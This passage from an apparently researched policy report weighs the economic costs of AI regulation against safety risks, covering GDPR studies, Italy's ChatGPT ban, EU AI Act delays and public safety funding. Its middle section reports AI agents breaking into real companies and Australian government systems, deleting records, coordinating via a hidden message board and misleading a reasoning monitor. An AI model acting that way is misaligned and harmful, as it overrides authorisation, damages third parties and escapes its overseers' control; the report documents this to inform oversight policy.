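| Anthropic, lowered estimate (US output per hour) | 1.0–1.2 | 10–13% |
| Projection from experiments with consultants and analysts | About 1.8 | 20% |

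Output per hour usually rises by more than TFP, because workers also get more equipment, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Forecasting Research, reports a survey of economists that ended in February 2026. The economists expected AI to become far more capable by 2030 but American GDP and productivity to stay close to their historical trends. They gave exceptionally rapid progress a 14% chance. Such progress could make both the economic gain and the danger much larger, so a high growth forecast is not by itself an argument against safety rules.

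### Using AI and hosting the industry

Most of the gain in these forecasts comes from using AI. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) describes one by Francesco Filippucci and co-authors, in which AI makes American GDP 13% larger after ten years, a gain of $4.16 trillion. They based the forecast on AI's effect on individual tasks, the share of each sector's tasks that AI can help with, and how quickly companies adopt it. None of these depends on where the AI's developer is based.

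Hosting the industry seems to have brought less so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because American builders import most of the equipment. The rise in AI-related share prices brings the total to about 0.6%, but that additional gain could vanish if prices fell. Some of the extra demand also pushes up interest rates, which holds back housebuilding.

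Furman stresses that this result comes from one model. Data centres are only part of the industry, and his simulation does not isolate the salaries, exports and taxes that come from hosting a developer. Even so, the economic gain that strict duties on developers threaten most is probably the smaller of the two.

Some governments hope that safety rules will create an industry. In November 2024 Britain's technology department counted about 520 firms selling AI assurance, meaning tests, audits and certificates that help buyers judge whether a system is trustworthy. It valued the market at about £1 billion and thought it could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. Even the larger figure is only about 0.2% of Britain's current output. It also overstates the benefit, because a testing company's revenue is a cost to its customers. The country gains from selling tests abroad and from the failures that testing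 prevents, but sales figures do not measure the value of prevented failures.

### What earlier laws cost

The EU's duties on developers of general-purpose AI models began only in August 2025, so economists have had to study older laws instead. They have mostly studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It restricts how companies may use personal data, and regulators can fine violators up to 4% of their yearly revenue.

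*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young technology companies in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. Relative to the American companies, the European ones made 17.6% fewer deals with investors each week, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. These figures cover only GDPR's first four months, when large platforms such as Google and Facebook had just announced how they would comply.

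The effect looks smaller over a longer period. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison with data from 2014 to 2019. American investors led 20.6% fewer European deals a month and put 13.2% less money into them. European investors led 13% fewer, but that drop was not statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor. NBER's summary of the study, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), reports that the lost American investment came to about $1.6 billion a year and that the effect weakened over time. Part of the early cost may therefore have come from uncertainty about what the law required.

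The comparison exaggerates Europe's loss if American investors moved money from European companies to American ones, because the difference then includes the American gain as well as the European loss.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found the largest effects. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and launches of new ones fell by 47%. Developers can rarely tell in advance which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps, not counting the value of better privacy.

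GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is based, so Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group to compare with. App launches had already begun to fall before May 2018. They attribute this to developers preparing for the law, but the market may also have been maturing. A similar fall in Apple's store makes a change in Google's policies an unlikely cause, but it does not rule out a slowdown that affected both stores. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app and one in eleven had decided not to launch one, in both cases because of the law. This is evidence of a real effect, although the survey could not reach developers who had already left the business.

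GDPR is a poor guide to rules for frontier developers. It applied to almost every company with an app or a customer list, and the fixed costs of compliance are hardest for the smallest companies to bear. It also reduced the advertising revenue that paid for many apps. A duty to test frontier models would fall on only a few companies that spend billions of dollars a year. The GDPR studies are more relevant to rules for the thousands of businesses that build AI into their own products.

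Labour law provides a cleaner test of whether regulation discourages invention. French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen compared companies on either side of that threshold. The share that innovate drops sharply just below it, as if companies were avoiding growth. Companies usually innovate more when demand in their export markets rises for reasons outside their control, but those just below the threshold respond much less.

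Aghion and colleagues fit a model to these patterns and estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. That would lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The comparison of companies near the line is persuasive, but the national figure depends on the model. The rules reduced only minor inventions, because companies willing to cross the line aimed for inventions big enough to justify it.

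AI laws have size thresholds too. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The leading developers are far above that threshold and could not compete below it, so it gives them little reason to hold back. A challenger close to the threshold might train a smaller model to avoid the duties. A threshold set well above what most companies can afford would therefore discourage fewer companies than the French one does.

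### When Italy lost ChatGPT

The most direct evidence about AI comes from Italy. Its data protection authority ruled that OpenAI was breaking privacy law, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country on 31 March 2023 and restored it on 28 April. Because the ruling came without warning, economists could compare Italy with its neighbours before and after it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the output of more than 36,000 programmers on GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before Italy banned ChatGPT and the four after. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two days of the ban, perhaps because they no longer had to find and fix ChatGPT's mistakes.

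Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Code*. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban, with the least experienced losing most. They argue that four days are too few to show an effect on software projects. A longer period captures slower effects, but it also gives unrelated differences between the countries more time to affect the result. In both studies, programmers could get round the ban with software that hid their location, and they could still use Copilot, GitHub's own AI coding tool.

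Investors seemed to expect more lasting damage. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, so the ban may have moved value between companies more than it destroyed it. A month without ChatGPT could hardly explain a gap that large, and the gap did not close in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had begun to worry about future regulation.

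All three studies measure the effect of taking a product away from users. A safety rule for developers would more often delay a new model while the old ones stayed on sale, so users would lose only the difference between the two. The 6.4% is therefore not an estimate of the loss from a testing requirement. But people depend on AI for much more now than they did in 2023, so a similar ban would probably do more damage today. Rules can also delay access without banning anything. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after its release in the United States and Britain. In the meantime, Google dealt with privacy regulators' concerns.

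### The EU AI Act and its postponement

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission expects compliance to add between €23,850 and €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. Song Tae-seop (2026), writing for the Korean news site Wikitree, gives an estimate of €29,300 per system a year. Both figures are forecasts because the duties have not yet taken effect.

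If companies ran 50,000 such systems at €40,400 a year each, the total cost would be about €2 billion a year, or roughly 0.01% of the EU's output. That is small for Europe, but the direct cost could be serious for some of its newest companies. A start-up with one product and yearly sales of €500,000 would spend 8% of its revenue. These figures exclude products that companies decide not to launch, which were the main loss in the app study.

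In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to postpone and simplify parts of the law. Parliament approved the package in June 2026 to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member governments, gave final approval later that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The current dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026.

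| Duty | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from December 2026 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

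The postponement mainly helps companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes. The duties on frontier developers went ahead on time. Smaller organisations also get simpler obligations, and the new bans cover AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who have not consented, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

The delay came partly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law; without one, it has to work out what the law requires. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard had appeared. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She is right that a later start does not make compliance cheaper, but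 it does help if the missing standards arrive in time, because companies would then know what to build.

### Whether regulation explains Europe's lag

Much of the pressure to simplify EU law came from a report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered to the Commission in September 2024. According to Jia and colleagues, Draghi blamed Europe's innovation gap with the United States on a weak venture capital market and the burden of regulation on young companies with high growth potential. He complained that the EU had about 100 laws on technology. But he also called for €750–800 billion of extra investment a year, which deregulation alone would not produce.

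Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP a year in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds of more than $1 billion, compared with 11 in the EU, and European funds have raised about $794 billion less in total than American ones.

The GDPR studies indicate how much of this gap one major law might explain. For an economy of about $16 trillion, the difference between 0.2% and 0.7% is about $80 billion a year. The $1.6 billion of American investment that Europe lost each year is 2% of that. The early estimates by Jia, Jin and Wagman imply a loss of about $8.4 billion over a full year, or roughly a tenth. GDPR is only one of many laws, and bad rules may also have left Europe with fewer companies worth investing in. Even so, explaining most of the gap would take several laws that each caused losses as large as the early estimates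 for GDPR. The gap also existed before GDPR took effect.

Europe's divided market is another explanation. A company that expands across the EU faces different languages, taxes and employment laws. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that barriers between EU countries do as much harm as a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. These figures are probably too high, since the method also counts people's preference for local products as a barrier. Some of the barriers are regulations, so Draghi's critics cannot treat fragmentation and regulation as wholly separate. However, a single European law on AI reduces fragmentation if the alternative is 27 national ones.

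Supporters of regulation also argue that clear rules make people more willing to use a technology, but rules can also discourage the organisations that have to buy it. Jia, Jin and Wagman describe research that points to both effects. In a field experiment by the economist Catherine Tucker, people clicked on personalised advertisements more often after a website gave them more control over their data, although advertisers used the data as before. But Tucker and Amalia Miller found that American hospitals adopted electronic records more slowly in states whose privacy laws limited the release of patients' information.

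Neither study is about AI. Surveys in which people call for AI regulation do not show that they would use AI more if it were regulated. The argument is most convincing where buyers cannot check safety themselves, as with an AI system that reads medical scans. It is weak for everyday chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people adopted before most of the rules existed.

### What a delay costs and what it has to achieve

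Suppose a safety rule makes every benefit of AI arrive a little later than it would have done. The country loses one year's worth of the eventual gain for each year of delay. To break even, the rule has to lower the probability of a disaster by at least

D × G / L

Here D is the delay in years, G is AI's eventual addition to yearly output as a share of that output, and L is the loss from the disaster, measured in years of output. The table applies this to a three-month delay in an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, about the size of America's. The last three columns show by how many percentage points the delay must reduce the probability of disaster.

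| AI's eventual gain | Cost of the delay | If the disaster costs $3 trillion | If it costs $30 trillion | If it costs $300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66% (Acemoglu) | $50 billion | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 6% (top of the OECD's range) | $450 billion | 15 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 20% (the highest forecast) | $1.5 trillion | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |

If AI adds 6% to output, a three-month delay is hard to justify by the risk of a $3 trillion disaster. The delay would have to lower the probability of the disaster by 15 points, which is possible only if that probability was at least 15% to begin with. At $10 million a life, as in Jones's model, the deaths of 1% of Americans would be a loss of roughly $30 trillion, and the delay would break even if it lowered the probability by 1.5 points, for example from 5% to 3.5%. At the same value per life, the loss of the whole American population would be about $3,400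 trillion, and a reduction of less than 0.05 points would be enough even with the highest forecast of growth.

The calculation overstates the cost of delay if the rule holds back only the newest models, because people keep the benefit of the older ones. It also counts only losses within one country. But it assumes that the economy catches up. A rule that permanently lowered annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, as Aghion and colleagues estimate for French labour law, would cost about $1.5 trillion in its first ten years, as much as the delay in the bottom row, and the loss would keep growing. Opponents of regulation therefore have a much stronger case against rules that discourage new companies year after year than against a fixed period of testing before release.

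The hardest number to estimate is how much a rule reduces the probability of disaster. Studies of investment, apps and share prices can measure what it costs, but not how many disasters it prevents. A three-month delay also achieves little if nobody uses the time to test the models and fix the problems found, or if a rival abroad releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

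## What deployed AI systems have shown about cross-border risk

In 2026, AI models built by four American companies broke into other organisations' computer systems. Most of the models were taking hacking tests at the time, without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The break-ins help test the premise that AI harm crosses borders, and measurements of how quickly models improve show whether lawmakers can keep up.

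### The break-ins of 2026

The best-known victim is Hugging Face, whose case Rogoff used to argue for putting safety first. About 700 AI agents took part in that attack in July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). Fortune reports that OpenAI's models had been helping one another through an internal message board without the company's knowledge. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face is based in New York, so this hack is poor evidence that harm crosses borders, although people all over the world use the site.

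OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and a fuller assessment in September added a fourth. In each case, a Claude model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used one of them to get into a security company's database.

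Anthropic at first treated these cases as operational failures because the models kept stating that their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

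Meta and Google, which had both hired the security testing company Irregular, had similar accidents. According to CTV News, Meta said a configuration error by Irregular had given its model internet access. Gizmodo could not establish whose site the model had entered. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May but reportedly took no data (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). A single partner had also built all the tests in Anthropic's four cases. There may therefore have been fewer separate mistakes than break-ins.

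The clearest cross-border case occurred in Australia. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It retrieved some non-public files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the breaches also affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. In October OpenAI disclosed that a model had also taken unpublished fire statistics from a New South Wales agency.

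Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything. The Australian case also weakens that reassurance, because OpenAI's agent broke into a government system to answer an ordinary research question. However, it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, so the case does not show that a commercial product would do the same.

| Developer | Where the harm fell | How the public found out |
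|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, based in New York | Hugging Face announced the hack, and OpenAI confirmed its role five days later |
| OpenAI | Federal and state agencies in Australia | The prime minister announced the Medicare case in September, 96 days after it happened |
| Anthropic | Organisations it has not named | Anthropic published reports in July and September |
| Google | Three outside companies | Google confirmed the break-ins in September, after a newspaper asked |
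| Meta | One outside company | Meta confirmed the break-in in August, after a press report |

Only the Australian victims in the table are clearly foreign. Anthropic notified the affected organisations but did not publish their names, so outsiders cannot tell which countries they are in. But a model with internet access can reach a foreign server as easily as a domestic one, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that borders made any difference. There is stronger evidence that AI harm can cross borders than there is for how much of it does.

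The harm so far has also been modest. The incidents caused no known deaths and nothing close to the $3 trillion disaster used as an example in earlier sections. They are rare too. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious as its four. However, its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed one of the four, and companies that never search for such incidents have none to report. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the few AI laboratories that had not disclosed a lapse.

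Most of the published facts come from the AI companies, which have mixed motives. Disclosing a break-in by a model embarrasses the company but also advertises how capable the model is, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the disclosures were partly marketing. Outside investigators make the record more trustworthy. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to its records and staff.

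### Which governments could act

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI has broken into someone else's systems. California, where all four companies have their headquarters, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. But all three states define a critical incident so narrowly that none of the break-ins clearly qualifies. Prosecutors would also struggle to use the main federal anti-hacking law, which requires proof that someone intended to gain access without permission.

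The EU has a wider reach, because its AI Act covers foreign developers that offer models there. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But OpenAI may not have had to report the hack. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The European Commission has stated that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes an even less clear case in Germany, where AI agents filled a wiki. This was not clearly a security breach or a serious harm under the EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed.

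Australia had a victim within its borders but little power over the developer. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in to the Medicare portal by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but took another 29 days to email Services Australia, which runs the portal. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office did not hear until nine days after the email, so Australia was responsible for part of the delay.

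A 15-day deadline like California's would have brought the warning forward by two weeks. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. A duty to monitor agents while they work might therefore achieve more than a shorter deadline. OpenAI told Australia that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff.

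OpenAI apologised and sent its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend, as the title *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) suggests. The official review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate and predicted more incidents. Australia accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One is that the government consider mandatory reporting, but the review creates no new duty and sets no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Another, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), concerns options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent an incident. New legislation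 on AI safety is not expected before 2027.

The review also recommends encouraging frontier companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, to give the government more leverage over them. This argument for hosting the industry is unusual because it treats economic gain as a means to safety. But Britain's experience under Sunak suggests that a government trying to attract these companies also has a reason to be lenient with them.

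### How fast the models improve

METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons on its tests, mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

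At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The table compares this growth with the EU's timetable, assuming the rate stays constant.

| Step in EU law | Time taken | Growth in time horizon over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| From the proposal to postpone parts of the AI Act to its approval | 7 months | 4 times |
| From the start of duties on general-purpose models to their enforcement | 12 months | 10 times |
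| Extra time before duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment | 16 months | 22 times |
| From the first draft of the AI Act to its entry into force | 40 months | About 2,200 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will continue for another 40 months, so the last figure mainly illustrates how quickly repeated doubling adds up. A longer time horizon also doesn't make a model proportionally more dangerous. The tasks have answers that are easy to check, unlike much of what people do at work or would need to do to cause a disaster.

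Slow lawmaking matters most when a law names particular products or dangers. The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act was in force by the time of the Hugging Face hack, but its list of serious incidents did not clearly cover the hack. A duty to test each new model before release doesn't become outdated when models improve, as long as regulators can update the tests. Legislatures can also move faster than the EU did. California, for example, introduced and passed its law within 2025.

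The evidence supports the claim that detailed rules are likely to be out of date when they take effect, but not the broader claim that technology always changes faster than the law. Governments need a body that can revise detailed rules without waiting for new legislation.

### What the open-weight gap means for one country's rules

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A government can require the developer of a closed model to refuse certain requests, watch for misuse and cut off users. These controls no longer protect people from a given ability once somebody can download an open-weight model with the same ability.

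Suppose a new closed model alarms legislators, and they take two years to pass a law. If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays the same, open-weight models will have matched that model 17 to 20 months before the law takes effect. The law would come too late for that model, though it could still slow the next generation of closed models.

The gap is also a rough guide to how long a national lead lasts. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so on cyber tasks America's advantage over what anyone can download is probably less than a year. A three-month delay for safety testing would use up between 43% and 75% of that advantage if the open-weight developers kept up their current pace. This gives opponents of American rules a real objection, but it also weakens their claim that the lead is worth extra risk, because the lead is only a few months. If followers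 partly copy the leaders, as Rogoff believes, delaying the leaders would slow the followers too.

These figures apply only to cyber tasks. Even if a downloadable model matches another model's test scores, its most dangerous uses, such as running hundreds of agents at once, would take more computing power than most people who download it have. Developers in China or the United States might also hold back better models than the ones they publish, so the gap between the two countries' public models can differ from the gap between their best ones.

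Defenders can use the months before open-weight models catch up to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models. OpenAI calls this period a "defender's window". CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports that more than 100 people signed an open letter urging organisations to prepare. AI companies would profit from selling defensive tools, but the advice is sound if the gap is as short as the institute estimates. The organisations most at risk may be too slow to benefit, since replacing an old government computer system can take years.

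### Whether ordinary security and national law would be enough

Sceptics see the break-ins as familiar security failures. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the faulty tests, and suggests that Congress require companies to report incidents. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, treats the Hugging Face hack as a failure of containment and thinks the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Official advice is similar. According to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*, an Australian advisory presents frontier AI as speeding up the exploitation of existing weaknesses. *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends ordinary precautions such as patching software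 and replacing old systems.

Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The sceptics are therefore right about those cases, and probably about Google's and Meta's, where the same kind of mistake left the tests connected to the internet.

Their explanation is less convincing for Hugging Face, because OpenAI had controls in place and its models got past them. Isolation also doesn't work when an agent needs the internet to do its job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

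Ordinary security also has to work at the victim's end, where it often fails. According to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report had not noticed that Claude had broken in. A sceptic could fairly answer that this is a reason to spend more on security.

Some of the remaining problems need AI safety research. Anthropic found that a monitor reading its models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models still did so about 30% of the time, and better training may explain the reduction.

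Because all four developers are American, one US federal law on isolating tests, monitoring agents and reporting break-ins could have covered every incident in the table. This is a serious objection to the claim that only a treaty or joint fund can deal with this kind of harm. But Congress has little reason to consider the harm that such a law would prevent in Australia, and the law would be less effective once people elsewhere can run equally capable open-weight models without safeguards.

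## Public money and joint safety programmes so far

Australia, Britain and Canada all support the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that Britain's AI Security Institute runs. It is the clearest case so far of governments paying for AI safety research together. The fund has raised £27 million, or about $36 million. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%* (2026). That is about 11,000 times the size of the fund.

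Capital spending pays for data centres, chips and other equipment rather than research, and some of it, such as spending on Amazon's warehouses, has nothing to do with AI. The comparison shows how small the fund is beside the industry, but not how much the industry spends on safety, which companies seldom publish. The gap is still growing. According to figures reported by Fortune, by October 2026 the four companies planned to invest up to about $740 billion that year, about 20,000 times the size of the fund.

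### What governments and donors spend

The budgets of the AI safety institutes are hard to compare because some figures are founding grants and others are yearly budgets. Britain's institute had about £66 million a year in 2025. In 2024 Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, and in 2025 Australia set aside A$29.9 million for a new one. The US Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, before the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Several of these figures are probably out of date, and they may leave out computing power from other departments and the free access to models that companies provide.

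Britain extended its lead in October 2026, when the government announced "an additional £120 million" for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) includes this money in its £415 million total for four security programmes.

| Programme | Public money | What it pays for |
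|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A laboratory that uses AI against biological threats (£100 million), disease tracking and medical countermeasures (£65 million) |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | AI tools that look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
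| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence, including £25 million for British innovators |

Only the institute's share, 29% of the total, is mainly for AI safety research and testing. Most of the rest pays for defences against attacks that AI could make easier. Those defences work whichever country's model an attacker uses, but many protect only Britain. Repairing a weakness in a British hospital's network does not protect a hospital in Sydney, whereas a better way to test models could help both. The theory of public goods would predict this split, since a government has the strongest reason to buy protection for its own citizens. Vaccines and early warnings of disease are partial exceptions because they also benefit other countries.

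The same announcement listed £206 million for other purposes, including an investment fund for British AI companies and an academy for chip designers, so security received about two-thirds of the itemised money. This is only weak evidence that ministers put safety before growth, because the Treasury also presented the security programmes as a way to attract investors and encourage businesses to use AI.

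All these sums are tiny compared with the optimal spending in Jones's model. The extra £120 million is about 0.004% of Britain's yearly output, so even the model's low figure of 1% would be about 250 times as much.

Private donors now spend on a similar scale. In July 2026 Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive called the grant its largest for technical AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. The base grant alone is three times the size of the Alignment Project, and the full amount is almost exactly what the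 British government added to its institute.

Donations also fill gaps in government work. Founders Pledge, which makes charitable grants, says that the British and American institutes and the EU's AI Office need outside expertise to do even their basic jobs. It made five grants in the first half of 2026 to strengthen testing and the institutions that use the results. Founders Pledge raises money for this work, so it has a reason to stress the need, but a shortage of skilled staff would be unsurprising because AI companies can pay far more than governments.

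### The Alignment Project

The fund began on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, and private investment for ideas that could become businesses. Anthropic also supplied computing power, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The first public backers were the UK's AI Security Institute, two British research funding agencies, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that receives government money. Several philanthropic funders joined them.

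In February 2026 the fund's total rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several private funders joined at the same time. The UK government justified the fund on economic as well as safety grounds. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to the use of AI and said alignment research would help remove it.

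The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals. It funded 60 projects in eight countries, or about one application in thirteen. If all £27 million went on grants, the average project received £450,000, and funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at that rate would have cost about £18 million more. Some of those 41 may have deserved rejection, but the number of applications suggests that a larger fund would have found more researchers to support, at least for academic work.

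The projects draw on several disciplines. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including whether letting a system forget some of what it learns would make it easier to control.

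Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta plans to estimate the rates of AI failures too rare for ordinary testing to find, using statistical methods developed for rare events. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of catching it. The model would still fail about a thousand times in a billion conversations with the public. Jiang's project is one of four in Canada that each receive C$165,000 for one year and may be extended for a second, according to Brooks (2026) in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.

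#### Who paid

The announcements do not divide the £27 million between governments, companies and charities, but OpenAI contributed 21% of it, so governments and charities together supplied at most 79%. If the total includes Amazon's credits at their full value of £5 million, companies supplied at least 39%. The companies' share is higher in either case, because Microsoft also contributed an unstated amount. CIFAR's C$1 million is a little over £500,000, or about 2% of the total.

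The fund is therefore joint in a limited sense. Three national governments took part, companies paid much of the cost, and the United States and China did not join. This is still more cooperation than simple free riding would predict, because British taxpayers are helping to pay for research abroad that everybody can use. The institute's smaller programmes do this too. Its Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profits in Britain and other countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, and an earlier scheme supports 20 projects on protecting society from AI failures.

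#### Why it was not repeated

In February the government and the AI Security Institute both said that a second round would open in the summer. The project's website, *The Alignment Project*, now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

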